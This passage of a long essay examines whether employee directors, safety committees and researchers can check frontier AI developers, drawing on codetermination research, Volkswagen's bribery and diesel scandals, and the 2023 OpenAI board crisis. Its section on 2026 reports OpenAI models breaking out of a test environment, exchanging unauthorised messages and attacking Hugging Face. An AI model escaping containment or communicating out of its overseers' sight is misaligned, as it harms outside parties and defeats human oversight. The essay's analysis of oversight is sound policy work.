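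The Norwegian evidence shows that a simple comparison can mislead. *Do Employees Benefit from Worker Representation on Corporate Boards?* (Blandhol, Mogstad and colleagues, 2020) followed people who changed jobs between 2004 and 2014. Those who moved to a firm with employee directors gained about 4% in wages compared with colleagues who moved between firms without them. Their pay was also safer. When a firm's value added fell by 10%, wages fell by 0.9% at firms without employee directors but by only 0.2% at firms with them.

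Both advantages disappeared once Blandhol and colleagues accounted for firm size and union membership. Large, unionized firms pay better and are also more likely to have employee directors. In Norway, workers gain the right to elect directors when their firm reaches a certain size. The share of firms with employee directors jumps at that threshold, but wages do not. Pay also changed little in the years after a firm gained its first employee director. The comparisons of hospital boards could also reflect other differences between the hospitals.

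Jäger, Noy and Schoefer reviewed this and other research in *What Does Codetermination Do?* (2022) and concluded that codetermination has a limited impact. They proposed three explanations: the laws give employees little authority, managers in these countries already consult employees informally, and unions and collective bargaining may leave little for codetermination to add. In an earlier version of the paper, they also tested whether the effects appear only when a whole country changes its rules. They found no evidence that reforms in Western Europe from the 1960s to the 2010s changed wages, productivity, investment or strikes, but their estimates were imprecise because there were few countries to compare.

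The effects may be small because the laws convey too little authority, in which case another country that copied them should expect equally small effects. But if the reason is that employers already consult workers informally, the same laws could matter more in the United States, where employers consult less. The review supports the first explanation with surveys in which representatives said they had little influence except over immediate working conditions. Stronger arrangements are rare. German coal and steel companies with more than 1,000 employees have had full parity since 1951, but nobody has tried the sociologist Isabelle Ferreras's proposal for two chambers that must both approve a decision.

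### Do employee directors lower a company's value?

Two older studies of share prices reached different conclusions. In one of them, *Capital, Labor, and the Firm* (2004), Gorton and Schmid found that large German companies whose employees held half the board seats traded at a discount of about 31% compared with companies where employees held a third. Average wages did not differ significantly, so higher pay per worker does not explain the discount. Gorton and Schmid thought employees were using their influence to keep staffing high.

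Fauver and Fuerst (2006), in *Does Good Corporate Governance Include Employee Representation?*, found that moderate employee representation was associated with higher company value. The association was strongest in industries where parts of a company have to coordinate closely and share information. They attributed it to employees bringing knowledge of daily operations to the board and monitoring managers more closely.

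The results are compatible if the first few employee directors mostly contribute information and further seats mostly shift control. But neither study separates the effect of board seats from other differences between companies as well as Jäger and colleagues' study of the 1994 reform does. The half-parity rule applies to companies with more than 2,000 employees, which differ from smaller ones in many ways, and a company near the threshold can cross it from one year to the next. The rule Jäger and colleagues studied depended on a company's founding date, which the company cannot change.

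A share price is also a poor measure of safety oversight. If employee directors persuaded a company to give up a profitable but dangerous product, its shares might fall even though the public was better off. A 31% discount would hurt investors, but it would not show that the board had become worse at preventing harm.

### What the evidence cannot show about catastrophic risk

Most of these studies measured pay, investment, productivity and job quality, because companies report such figures every year. Disasters are too rare to study this way. Suppose employee directors halved the yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 0.5%. Over ten years, 100 companies with such directors would have five disasters on average, and 100 without them would have ten. But if the directors made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in four. The small effects in the economic literature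 are therefore compatible with either a large effect on safety or none.

The studies are more useful as evidence about whether employee directors harm a company. They give little support to the fear that a minority of elected directors would drive away capital, at least at the small German corporations in the 1994 comparison. A frontier AI developer spends far more on equipment per employee, so its investors may care more about who controls it. Still, Jensen and Meckling's prediction alone is not enough to show that employee directors would ruin such a company.

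The bigger difficulty is that employees elect these representatives to look after employees, and in the studies they seem best at protecting jobs. On a supervisory board, they have a legal duty to act in the company's interest, but they still need their colleagues' votes to keep the seat. When a pause in training threatens bonuses or jobs, an elected director may have as much reason to oppose it as the chief executive. But the director could hear about a danger early, because a worried researcher may find it easier to approach an elected colleague than an executive.

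An election might not choose a researcher. At a developer with 3,000 employees, people in sales, operations and administration could easily outnumber those who train and test models. They may care just as much about safety, but they would lack the technical knowledge that justifies giving researchers a seat. A company could reserve a seat for research staff, much as German law reserves one for executive staff, but that would give researchers more influence than their numbers warrant.

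### Volkswagen

Volkswagen is hard to reconcile with the view that employee power improves oversight, since its employees have more power than German law usually grants. They hold ten of the twenty seats on the supervisory board. The state of Lower Saxony, which owns a fifth of the voting shares and has a strong interest in local jobs, appoints two of the shareholders' ten members, so the state and the employees together have a majority. A special law on Volkswagen, which the 1976 act left in force, also requires two-thirds of the board to approve new or relocated factories, so the employ ​ees' members alone can block such plans.

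From the mid-1990s until 2005, the company secretly paid nearly €2 million in special bonuses to Klaus Volkert, who chaired its works council and sat on the supervisory board. It also paid for luxury trips and prostitutes for council members. Peter Hartz, the executive in charge of personnel, confessed to his part in the payments and received a fine and a suspended two-year prison sentence in 2007. In 2008, a court sentenced Volkert to two years and nine months in prison.

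Protection against dismissal did not help here, because it guards representatives against punishment, not favours. The Works Constitution Act forbids both, but favours are harder to detect because a representative who receives a secret bonus, unlike one who is punished, has good reason to keep quiet. Volkert's colleagues could have voted him out, but they did not know about the money.

What counts as a favour can also be unclear. Under German law, a council member's pay should keep pace with that of comparable colleagues, so the company has to estimate how a full-time representative's career would otherwise have progressed. In January 2023, the Federal Court of Justice overturned the acquittals of four former Volkswagen managers accused of approving excessive pay for council members. The sums would be much larger at an AI company, where a leading researcher who gave up research to represent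 colleagues could plausibly claim millions of dollars a year as ordinary pay.

The diesel fraud raises a different problem. In September 2015, American regulators accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

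Some Volkswagen engineers objected to the software almost from the start. The company accepted a statement of facts when it pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017. According to that statement, engineers questioned whether the software was proper in autumn 2006 and took the matter to a more senior supervisor. He decided to go ahead and told them, in substance, not to get caught. As at Thiokol, the objection stopped with a manager who had an interest in the project.

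No public finding shows that the employee members of Volkswagen's supervisory board knew about the software before 2015. They could not vote against the plan because it never came before them. They could have asked how the company met the American emissions limits, but they would have had to rely on managers for the answer, as the shareholders' representatives did.

The works council was closer to the engineers, but pollution from the company's products was not its responsibility. The law requires councils to check that employers obey the rules that benefit employees, and to promote environmental protection in the workplace. Those duties cover fumes in a paint shop, but not the exhaust of a car the company sold in California.

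Employees also stood to gain from the fraud while it worked, because diesel sales supported jobs in Volkswagen's factories. Afterwards, their representatives concentrated on limiting the damage to the workforce. In November 2016, the company and the works council agreed to cut up to 30,000 jobs but ruled out compulsory layoffs in Germany until 2025, a considerable gain for the employees who had elected the representatives.

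This does not show that Volkswagen would have behaved better without codetermination. Companies with no employee directors have committed equally large frauds, and nobody can count the schemes that managers dropped because an elected colleague might ask about them. Still, an engineer who took the problem to the works council in 2006 would have reached people whom managers could hardly fire, but who had no duty to investigate the software and no right to stop the cars from going on sale.

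## Who holds formal technical authority at frontier AI developers?

Some bodies at frontier AI developers can stop a release, whereas a German works council cannot stop its employer from selling a product. Most of this power is held by people other than the researchers who build and test the models. At OpenAI, employees advise on releases, the chief executive decides, and a committee of the nonprofit that controls the company can halt a release. At Anthropic, a trust picks most of the directors, and the seven co-founders, several of them researchers, control most other votes.

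### How OpenAI decides on a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) covers three kinds of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It sets two thresholds for each. A model at the "High" level makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" level could open an unprecedented route to severe harm, so it needs safeguards even during development.

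If a new model does well on tests of biological skill, staff describe what it can do in one report and how well its safeguards work in another. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, reviews both reports and may ask outside specialists for an opinion. The group judges how much risk would remain after the safeguards and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk.

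The group has only a weak right to be consulted. The chief executive or his delegate appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who makes the final decision within the group. Leadership can also decide without the group, which under the framework has no ability to "filibuster". A member who advises against a launch may need the same executive to reappoint her a few months later. The group can still have real authority, because an executive with little time to study the evidence will often follow its advice.

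Other employees have the right to request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for highly sensitive material. OpenAI also promises to document the group's reasoning, so if an executive rejects its advice, there is a record that colleagues can ask about.

In May 2026, OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its obligations under Californian and European law. The new document relies on the older one for the details of who decides on a release. The Safety Advisory Group and several senior officials can propose changes to the new framework, but the legal department runs the process. Material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight", which is less than a right to reject them. The board of an Irish subsidiary oversees the risks for the purposes of European law. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from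 November 2026, the company also requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before it moves from internal use to release.

### The committee that can halt a release

The Safety and Security Committee is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, not the company's. Its powers rest partly on the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed so that the state would not object to its restructuring. The committee oversees both the development and deployment of models, and it can require safeguards and halt a release. The agreement also obliges the company to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security.

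On safety and security questions, the agreement also lifts the usual duty of a public benefit corporation's directors to weigh stockholders' financial interests. On these questions, OpenAI's directors and the committee's members may consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, so a member can vote to delay a profitable model without having to justify the lost revenue.

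The agreement gives no executive the right to lift a halt. The Foundation's board could try to narrow the committee's powers, but it would have to notify the attorney general before any material change. The agreement does not expressly require his consent, but OpenAI promised that the committee would keep its power to halt releases. The agreement ends only if both sides consent, and a San Francisco court hears disputes about it. OpenAI would therefore find it harder to withdraw this power than to replace a member of the Safety Advisory Group.

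The scope of the committee's power is less clear. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford professor of law and business, expected the committee to have a "pretty active role", according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Its chair, Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press in an interview carried by Fortune (2025) that it would deal with the whole range of safety and security issues, not just threats to human existence. He gave the example of a chatbot so badly designed that it harms people's mental health. But Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has not published its interpretation of "safety and security". Outsiders therefore can't tell which of the company's actions need the committee's approval.

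### Kolter and Christiano

Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, has chaired the committee since 2024. Under the agreement with California, the chair sits on the Foundation's board but may not sit on the company's. He can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees as a non-voting observer, and he receives the information the company's directors regularly get, along with anything else they see about AI safety and security. He can use this information when exercising his formal power over releases, which comes from the committee.

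Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) records a condition that, within a year, the Foundation have at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who do not serve on the company's board.

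For most of that year Kolter was the only one. In September 2026, less than two months before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Like Kolter, he attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. His appointment fits Delaware's wording of the condition, but California's version refers to a "current" director of the Foundation, which could mean someone already on the board in 2025.

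Christiano is a technical researcher who now has governance power over a former employer. From 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. He did early work on a widely used method of training models with human feedback, and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He understands the work well enough to question a test result, and no OpenAI executive sets his duties or reviews his performance. But his direct experience of the company's internal work is five years old, and methods have changed a lot since then.

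He is also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates frontier models. To avoid a conflict of interest, he recuses himself from the center's work on all matters related to OpenAI and from all its model evaluations, including evaluations of competitors' models. The recusals apply only to his government work, so he can still judge every model for OpenAI's committee.

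Christiano wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, figures he described as subjective. He added that joining was not an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour they can verify. The Foundation evidently did not choose him for his willingness to agree in public. It will be harder for him to show that his private disagreement is effective, because much of what the committee sees is confidential.

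Two expert members also need help to examine a large company's models. *Not For Private Gain* notes that the committee consists of part-time directors and found no public evidence of staff dedicated to supporting its oversight. The company must give the Foundation the people and services it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board has the final say if they disagree about what is reasonable. The board could therefore use this power to get the committee independent staff. Without such staff, the committee relies largely on reports from the people it oversees. However, OpenAI began a pilot in November 2026 with four outside assessors, named in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

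### Anthropic's safety officer

Anthropic has no committee with an equivalent public mandate to stop a release. Its main internal rules are in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, examines the version released in February 2026. A Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance, and staff can report suspected breaches anonymously. An outside party checks once a year whether Anthropic has followed the main procedures.

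Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Officer was a co-founder, Sam McCandlish. In October 2024 the company announced that another co-founder, the physicist Jared Kaplan, would succeed him. Under the policy at the time, the officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough. The officer therefore did more than advise, because the chief executive could not decide alone. A co-founder is also harder to intimidate than an ordinary employee. But Kaplan helped set the strategy whose risks he has to judge, and he belongs to the group that controls most of the company's votes.

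Version 3.0, from 2026, weakened the rules that an officer could invoke. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to pause if a model approached a danger threshold before the required safeguards were ready, so an officer could object simply by showing that a safeguard was missing. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment. Anthropic argues that pausing alone could let less careful competitors take the lead, and that the old rule gave it a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold.

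Williams and Freund accept much of this reasoning and had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. The commitment had always been conditional, since earlier versions let the company lower its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones. The practical loss may be small, but the officer has one fewer rule to cite.

In place of the pause, the policy requires a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses Anthropic's models and explains why the company is going ahead. Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report if the decision to go ahead relies partly on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what competitors' models already pose. This gives the trustees something close to a veto in those cases, although the company's staff write the report and can choose whether to rely on marginal risk. Williams and Freund suggest requiring the board's approval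 before the company releases any model above a certain level of capability, a simpler rule that Anthropic did not adopt.

Anthropic's staff have a stronger right to information than OpenAI's. Anthropic employees with regular clearance receive the unredacted Risk Reports, while OpenAI's staff have to ask for a summary.

### The trust, the founders and the staff

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. The prospectus divides the votes among five classes of stock.

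| Class | Holder | Voting rights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors and other stockholders | One vote per share |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires them |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| F | A company that belongs to the seven co-founders | A single share with 50.1% of the vote on general matters |
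| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on certain limited matters |

Anthropic's board has seven directors, and the trust chooses four of them. All stockholders vote on the other three, but in practice the founders choose them because they hold 50.1% of the votes. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, are both directors, and she chairs the board.

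If the trust's four directors agree, they can outvote the other three and replace the chief executive. To stop a release, they would first have to bring the question to the board, which apparently has no explicit mandate to decide it. The trustees would have to act through the directors, and by the time they replaced directors who had approved a dangerous model, the model might already be public.

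The trust's power has limits. Anthropic says the trust "generally" has authority to elect and remove the company's directors. If Mowshowitz is right that founders and employees can together overrule the trust, employees would decide a dispute between founders and trustees. For example, a researcher's vote could help decide whether the trustees could remove a chief executive whom the founders supported.

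This gives ordinary researchers at Anthropic a vote on who governs the company, which their counterparts at OpenAI do not appear to have. Anthropic's researchers share that vote with colleagues in sales and administration, and they cannot use it to stop a particular model. The staff might also side with the founders for reasons unrelated to safety, just as elected employee directors in Germany have reasons to protect jobs.

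The founders lose control if fewer than three of them remain in their holding company for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg's account of the filing. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after that, but thinks it looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees' backgrounds, mostly in health, finance and national security, support that view. As the founders leave, formal control of the company could therefore pass from people who have trained large models to trustees who have not.

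Until then, the founders who are researchers have more formal power than any other technical experts at these companies. Their position is a poor test of whether researchers can check their superiors, because they are the management that researchers below them would have to question, and they answer only to a board that they partly elect.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind gives senior staff a right of approval that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group lacks. When a test shows that a model is nearing a dangerous capability, the company has to draw up a response. The February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* assigns approval of that response to governance bodies such as the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and a compliance council at Google. In 2025, Shane Legg, a scientist and co-founder, led the AGI Safety Council, while the chief operating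 officer and a senior director of responsibility chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council. Like Anthropic's Kaplan, Legg was both a researcher with formal authority and one of the company's leaders.

The wording leaves Google room to choose which council has to agree. All three are internal, so the company could also withdraw their authority.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, also from February 2025, describes an arrangement closer to OpenAI's. Researchers and other specialists have a right to be consulted. They assess a model, and a leadership team then approves the release, asks for more tests or requires further safeguards. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, controls a majority of Meta's votes, so other stockholders cannot outvote him in board elections.

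xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 provides for "risk owners", staff responsible for reducing particular risks. This responsibility is not governance power, because a risk owner may be accountable for a risk without having any right to delay the model that causes it.

### Where the roles fall on the five grades

The table lists the highest grade of governance power that each holder has, together with its main limit.

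| Holder | Highest grade | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's staff | Information | They must ask, and receive a summary |
| Anthropic's staff with regular clearance | Information on Risk Reports | Reports appear every three to six months |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Consultation | Leadership appoints it and can decide without it |
| Meta's specialist reviewers | Consultation | A leadership team decides |
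| Anthropic's employee stockholders | Vote | Only certain limited matters |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Joint decision with the chief executive, under the 2024 policy | Anthropic can rewrite the policy |
| Google DeepMind's councils | Approval of responses to dangerous capabilities | Google can choose which council decides |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Stop authority | Part-time members who depend on the company's reports |
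| Anthropic's co-founders | Appointment of three directors | The trust appoints the other four |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Appointment of four directors | Founders and employees can overrule it together |
| OpenAI Foundation's board | Appointment of all the company's directors | Most members also sit on the company's board |

Ordinary researchers appear mainly in the upper rows. Employees further down tend to be founders or senior executives, and the other holders mostly come from outside the companies. This protects the people with the strongest powers from pressure by a manager, but they are usually not the people who first see a worrying result. A strong legal right may also fail in practice, as it did when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and he returned within days.

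### How the arrangements performed in 2026

Kolter gave the best public evidence that the committee uses its power when he testified in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's restructuring. Not For Private Gain reports that he said the committee had twice formally requested a model's delay, and that on many other occasions it had delayed a model by asking for more information before its final review. He recalled no pushback. His account doesn't identify the models or show whether the delays led to any changes. It does suggest that the right to demand information can slow a release without a formal halt, because executives need the committee to finish its review.

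The committee has less obvious control over what happens before a release. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By the coalition's account, a team had noticed in May that AI agents were exchanging messages they should not have been able to send, but did not understand why this mattered. On June 27, staff connected suspicious activity to a test and advised that it did not need to be stopped. After the agents crashed an internal server on July 4, OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later.

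OpenAI later said that the committee would oversee the investigation. It is not publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings. Its authority covers model development, so it could probably have intervened, but only if someone had brought the problem to it. The employees who knew about the problem treated it as a technical fault. A right to stop a release would not have helped, because the damage came from models that OpenAI had not released.

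The incident also exposed a gap in the written rules. OpenAI had promised to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level. It announced a rewrite on August 18 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the Astra model had reached that level for cyberattacks. Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI was devising safeguards as it went, without the standards it had promised to set beforehand. The Safety Advisory Group had to judge the company's most dangerous model so far without settled criteria for what counted as safe enough. Engineers at Thiokol had been in a similar position because there was no minimum launch temperature.

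OpenAI paused some of its training and evaluation work as Astra neared the Critical level. It restarted its largest training run on August 28, four days before it confirmed that Astra had reached that level. Not For Private Gain lists safeguards for Astra including isolated test environments, tighter limits on its network and tool access, and additional monitoring.

The pause shows that OpenAI will accept some delay when a model nears a danger threshold. It is weaker evidence that formal checks work, because the coalition does not say who decided to pause, and because the attack on Hugging Face had made another failure unusually damaging for OpenAI. A harder test would be a model that the chief executive wanted to release despite the safety staff's opposition.

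The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) adds that nobody appeared to have lost a job. OpenAI denied the report, but the *Financial Times* did not withdraw it. An OpenAI spokesperson said the team still existed, with research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

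Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for particular dangers, but they disagree about whether these people still form a team. This matters because some risks involve more than one specialty. A model that is good at both finding security flaws and improving itself may be more dangerous than either specialist would conclude alone, so someone has to combine their findings before the Safety Advisory Group sees them.

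If OpenAI's description is right, that person is probably Jain. A single head of safety can have more influence with the chief executive than several specialists. But the specialists then depend on one executive to pass on their concerns, and she works for the person who decides on the release. When NASA's technical authorities disagree with a program manager, they can take the dispute up a separate chain of command.

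## How do pay, ownership and loyalty bend a researcher's judgement?

A separate chain of command can protect a specialist from her manager, but it doesn't change what she owns. Frontier AI developers pay researchers partly in company stock, so a researcher who votes on a release has a financial stake in the decision. She may also be proud of the model or close to the people who built it.

### What a delay costs a shareholder

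Suppose a researcher on her employer's board holds $10 million of the company's stock. The board is considering a delay that it expects to cut the company's valuation by 5%. She would lose $500,000 if the delay went ahead, while a director who owns no stock would lose nothing.

Shareholders can also gain from caution, because an accident would hurt the share price. If a serious accident would halve the price, the researcher gains financially from the delay only if it lowers the chance of an accident by more than ten percentage points. A reduction of three points might matter enormously to the public, but she would still be richer if the company released the model on time. She also cannot lose more than her shares are worth, however much an accident harms other people.

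Employees' stock usually vests, or becomes theirs, in instalments over several years, and they forfeit the unvested part if they leave. Suppose the researcher has $4 million of unvested stock and thinks that opposing the chief executive would raise her risk of dismissal by ten percentage points. Her expected loss is $400,000, whichever side wins the vote. Her vote affects the share price only if it decides the outcome. If there is a one in five chance of that, and the fall in the share price would cost her $500,000, her expected loss from the fall is $100,000. Unvested stock could therefore influence her more than the share price does.

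At a private company, staff can usually sell stock only when the company arranges a sale. A delay announced just before a sale could lower the stock price or stop the sale, so researchers have the most to lose from caution at those times.

Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since November 19, 2026. Its roughly 5,300 employees held a combined $232 billion of stock, an average of about $44 million each, according to reports cited in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026). Most employees probably hold less than that, since early employees received stock when it was far cheaper, but a senior researcher could easily hold $10 million.

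Staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, as Dina reported in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (2026). Many employees cannot sell most of the rest until spring 2027. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) lists dates from December 15 onwards when batches of shares, not all held by staff, can be sold. Anyone who plans to sell on one of those dates has a reason to want no bad news beforehand. Securities law forbids a researcher-director from trading on knowledge of an unannounced delay, but she can still prefer that the delay come later.

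The share price has swung widely. Based on closing prices in Canelakes's *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026) and Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026), shares worth $10 million at the first day's close were worth about $8.4 million by November 24. A 5% loss looks small by comparison, so researchers might be less sensitive to it. But a researcher who voted for the delay would know she was partly responsible for it, whereas the market moves however she votes.

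Selling some stock can reduce the financial pressure on a researcher's judgement, though not for everyone. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders sold about $280 million of shares at the offering price of $83, enough that most people would need no more. The Associated Press valued 80% of the founders' equity at $112 billion, which implies an average of about $20 billion each. A founder with that much would still lose about $1 billion if the shares fell 5%.

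### Pride, friendship and loyalties elsewhere

A researcher with no stock could still have a conflict of interest. If she spent a year training a model, she may blame an ambiguous test result on a flaw in the test. If her friends worked through weekends to meet the launch date, voting for a delay would let them down. She may be honest and not notice either influence. These interests are hard to regulate because a director can declare how many shares she owns but not how much a friendship affects her.

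A researcher's belief that her own company is the safest is a more awkward influence on her judgement, because it may be true. A researcher who holds it can argue that any delay would hand the lead to a less careful rival. She could argue this whether a model was safe or dangerous, so no test result would count against the argument. Anthropic used similar reasoning when it dropped its commitment to pause, and Mowshowitz takes its prospectus to mean that the company will not slow frontier AI development on its own.

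Loyalties outside the company may make a researcher more cautious. She may have friends who think all frontier development is reckless, or hope to move to a foundation that shares their view, and she could lose their respect by voting for release. She might then support delays that the evidence doesn't justify, which can harm people, for example by keeping a useful medical tool from patients.

### The OpenAI crisis of November 2023

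In November 2023, Ilya Sutskever used his seat on OpenAI's board to help remove the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist, a co-founder and one of six directors. The others were Altman, president and board chair Greg Brockman, and three people who did not work for the company: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

Sutskever testified in October 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's restructuring, that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). He said it became feasible only after several directors left and most of the board was no longer "obviously friendly" with Altman. When the outside directors asked him for evidence, he wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He sent it only to them, by disappearing email, because he thought that if Altman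 learned of the discussions, he would find a way to end them.

Most of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. One section accused Altman of lying to her about a colleague's opinion on the board that reviewed the safety of new releases. Sutskever did not check this with the colleague. He conceded in 2025 that he did not know whether the model in question had gone through the review, and said he had learned how important firsthand knowledge is.

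On Friday, November 17, the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it but giving no examples. It also removed Brockman as chair, and he quit the same day. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, trace what followed. By Saturday, investors and employees were pressing for Altman's return. On Monday, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, said it would hire both men. Nearly 670 of about 700 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow them to Microsoft unless the board reinstated both and resigned. Later press counts put the total at more than 700 of about 770 employees.

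Murati's name headed the letter, and Sutskever also signed it. That day he said publicly that he "deeply regrets" his role, as Hetzner and Ivanova reported in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (2023). He also voted to reinstate Altman, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). By Wednesday, Altman was back as chief executive. Of the four directors who had removed him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board.

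Many employees had money at stake that week. OpenAI had been preparing to let staff sell shares to investors led by Thrive Capital, at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value earlier that year. News outlets reported that Altman's dismissal had put the sale in doubt, but it went ahead after he returned.

### Money, loyalty or distrust?

The share sale makes money a plausible motive for signing the letter. Staff who had expected to sell at a high price risked holding stock in a company with few employees left. Signing also carried little risk, because the letter said Microsoft had promised them all jobs.

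Sutskever testified that he was not concerned about losing his equity that weekend. His lawyer instructed him not to reveal what it had been worth. At the trial in May 2026, he disclosed a stake of nearly $7 billion, according to 94.1 The Duke's *Former OpenAI executive Sutskever discloses nearly $7 billion stake in AI firm* (2026). Musk's lawyers asked the judge to treat him as a hostile witness because of the stake. *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports that she declined but gave both sides extra leeway in questioning him.

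Owning stock did not stop Sutskever from voting to remove Altman that Friday. But he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way, and may not have realized that the vote would endanger the company. By Monday the danger was obvious, and anyone who wanted OpenAI to survive would have changed sides, whether to protect his own shares or for other reasons.

Loyalty to OpenAI explains both of Sutskever's decisions. At the trial, he said he felt "a great deal of ownership" over the company (quoted in Slashdot, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Testifies In OpenAI Trial*). He raised concerns about Altman because he feared that OpenAI could be destroyed, and he gave much the same reason for signing the letter (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026).

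The same attachment affected how Sutskever saw the alternatives. That weekend the board discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He was very unhappy about the idea, and recalled that the other directors were more supportive, especially Toner. He also recalled executives warning that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and Toner replying, in substance, that its destruction could be consistent with its mission.

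As an independent director, Toner held no OpenAI stock, but OpenAI's lawyer asked questions suggesting that Toner had loyalties elsewhere. Toner had been associated with Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work and whose co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Anthropic's president. In October 2023, Toner had also published an article that Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic. These ties don't establish why she acted as she did, and the lawyer represented a company whose chief executive Toner had helped dismiss. Still, directors weighing a merger with Anthropic needed to know about Toner's ties as well as Sutskever's stock.

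The signatories blamed the board's conduct, calling the directors incompetent and criticizing how they had removed Altman. Their letter also asked for two new independent directors, which suggests they didn't simply want less oversight. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he couldn't get clear answers from board members, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Sutskever said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced.

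Fuller explanations became public only after the crisis. At the trial, Toner described "a pattern of behavior" concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Murati said Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth. Altman testified that he believes he is honest. Employees might have demanded his return even if they had heard all this in 2023, since Murati knew most of it and still signed the demand.

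The evidence doesn't show how much each of the three motives influenced the staff as a whole. About 95% signed, so too few refused for us to learn much by comparing their shareholdings with those of the signers, and some may have signed mainly because their colleagues did. Loyalty to the company seems to fit Sutskever's actions best. But most of the evidence about his motives comes from his own testimony, and when he gave his deposition he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his legal fees.

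The crisis provides less evidence about technical judgement. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, led to the dismissal. Sutskever's complaints were mostly about management, in which a chief scientist has no special expertise. They do not show how he would have voted on a profitable model that he considered dangerous.

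### What happens when advisers declare a conflict

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse. Yet virtually all policies on such conflicts rely on disclosure, according to *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah).

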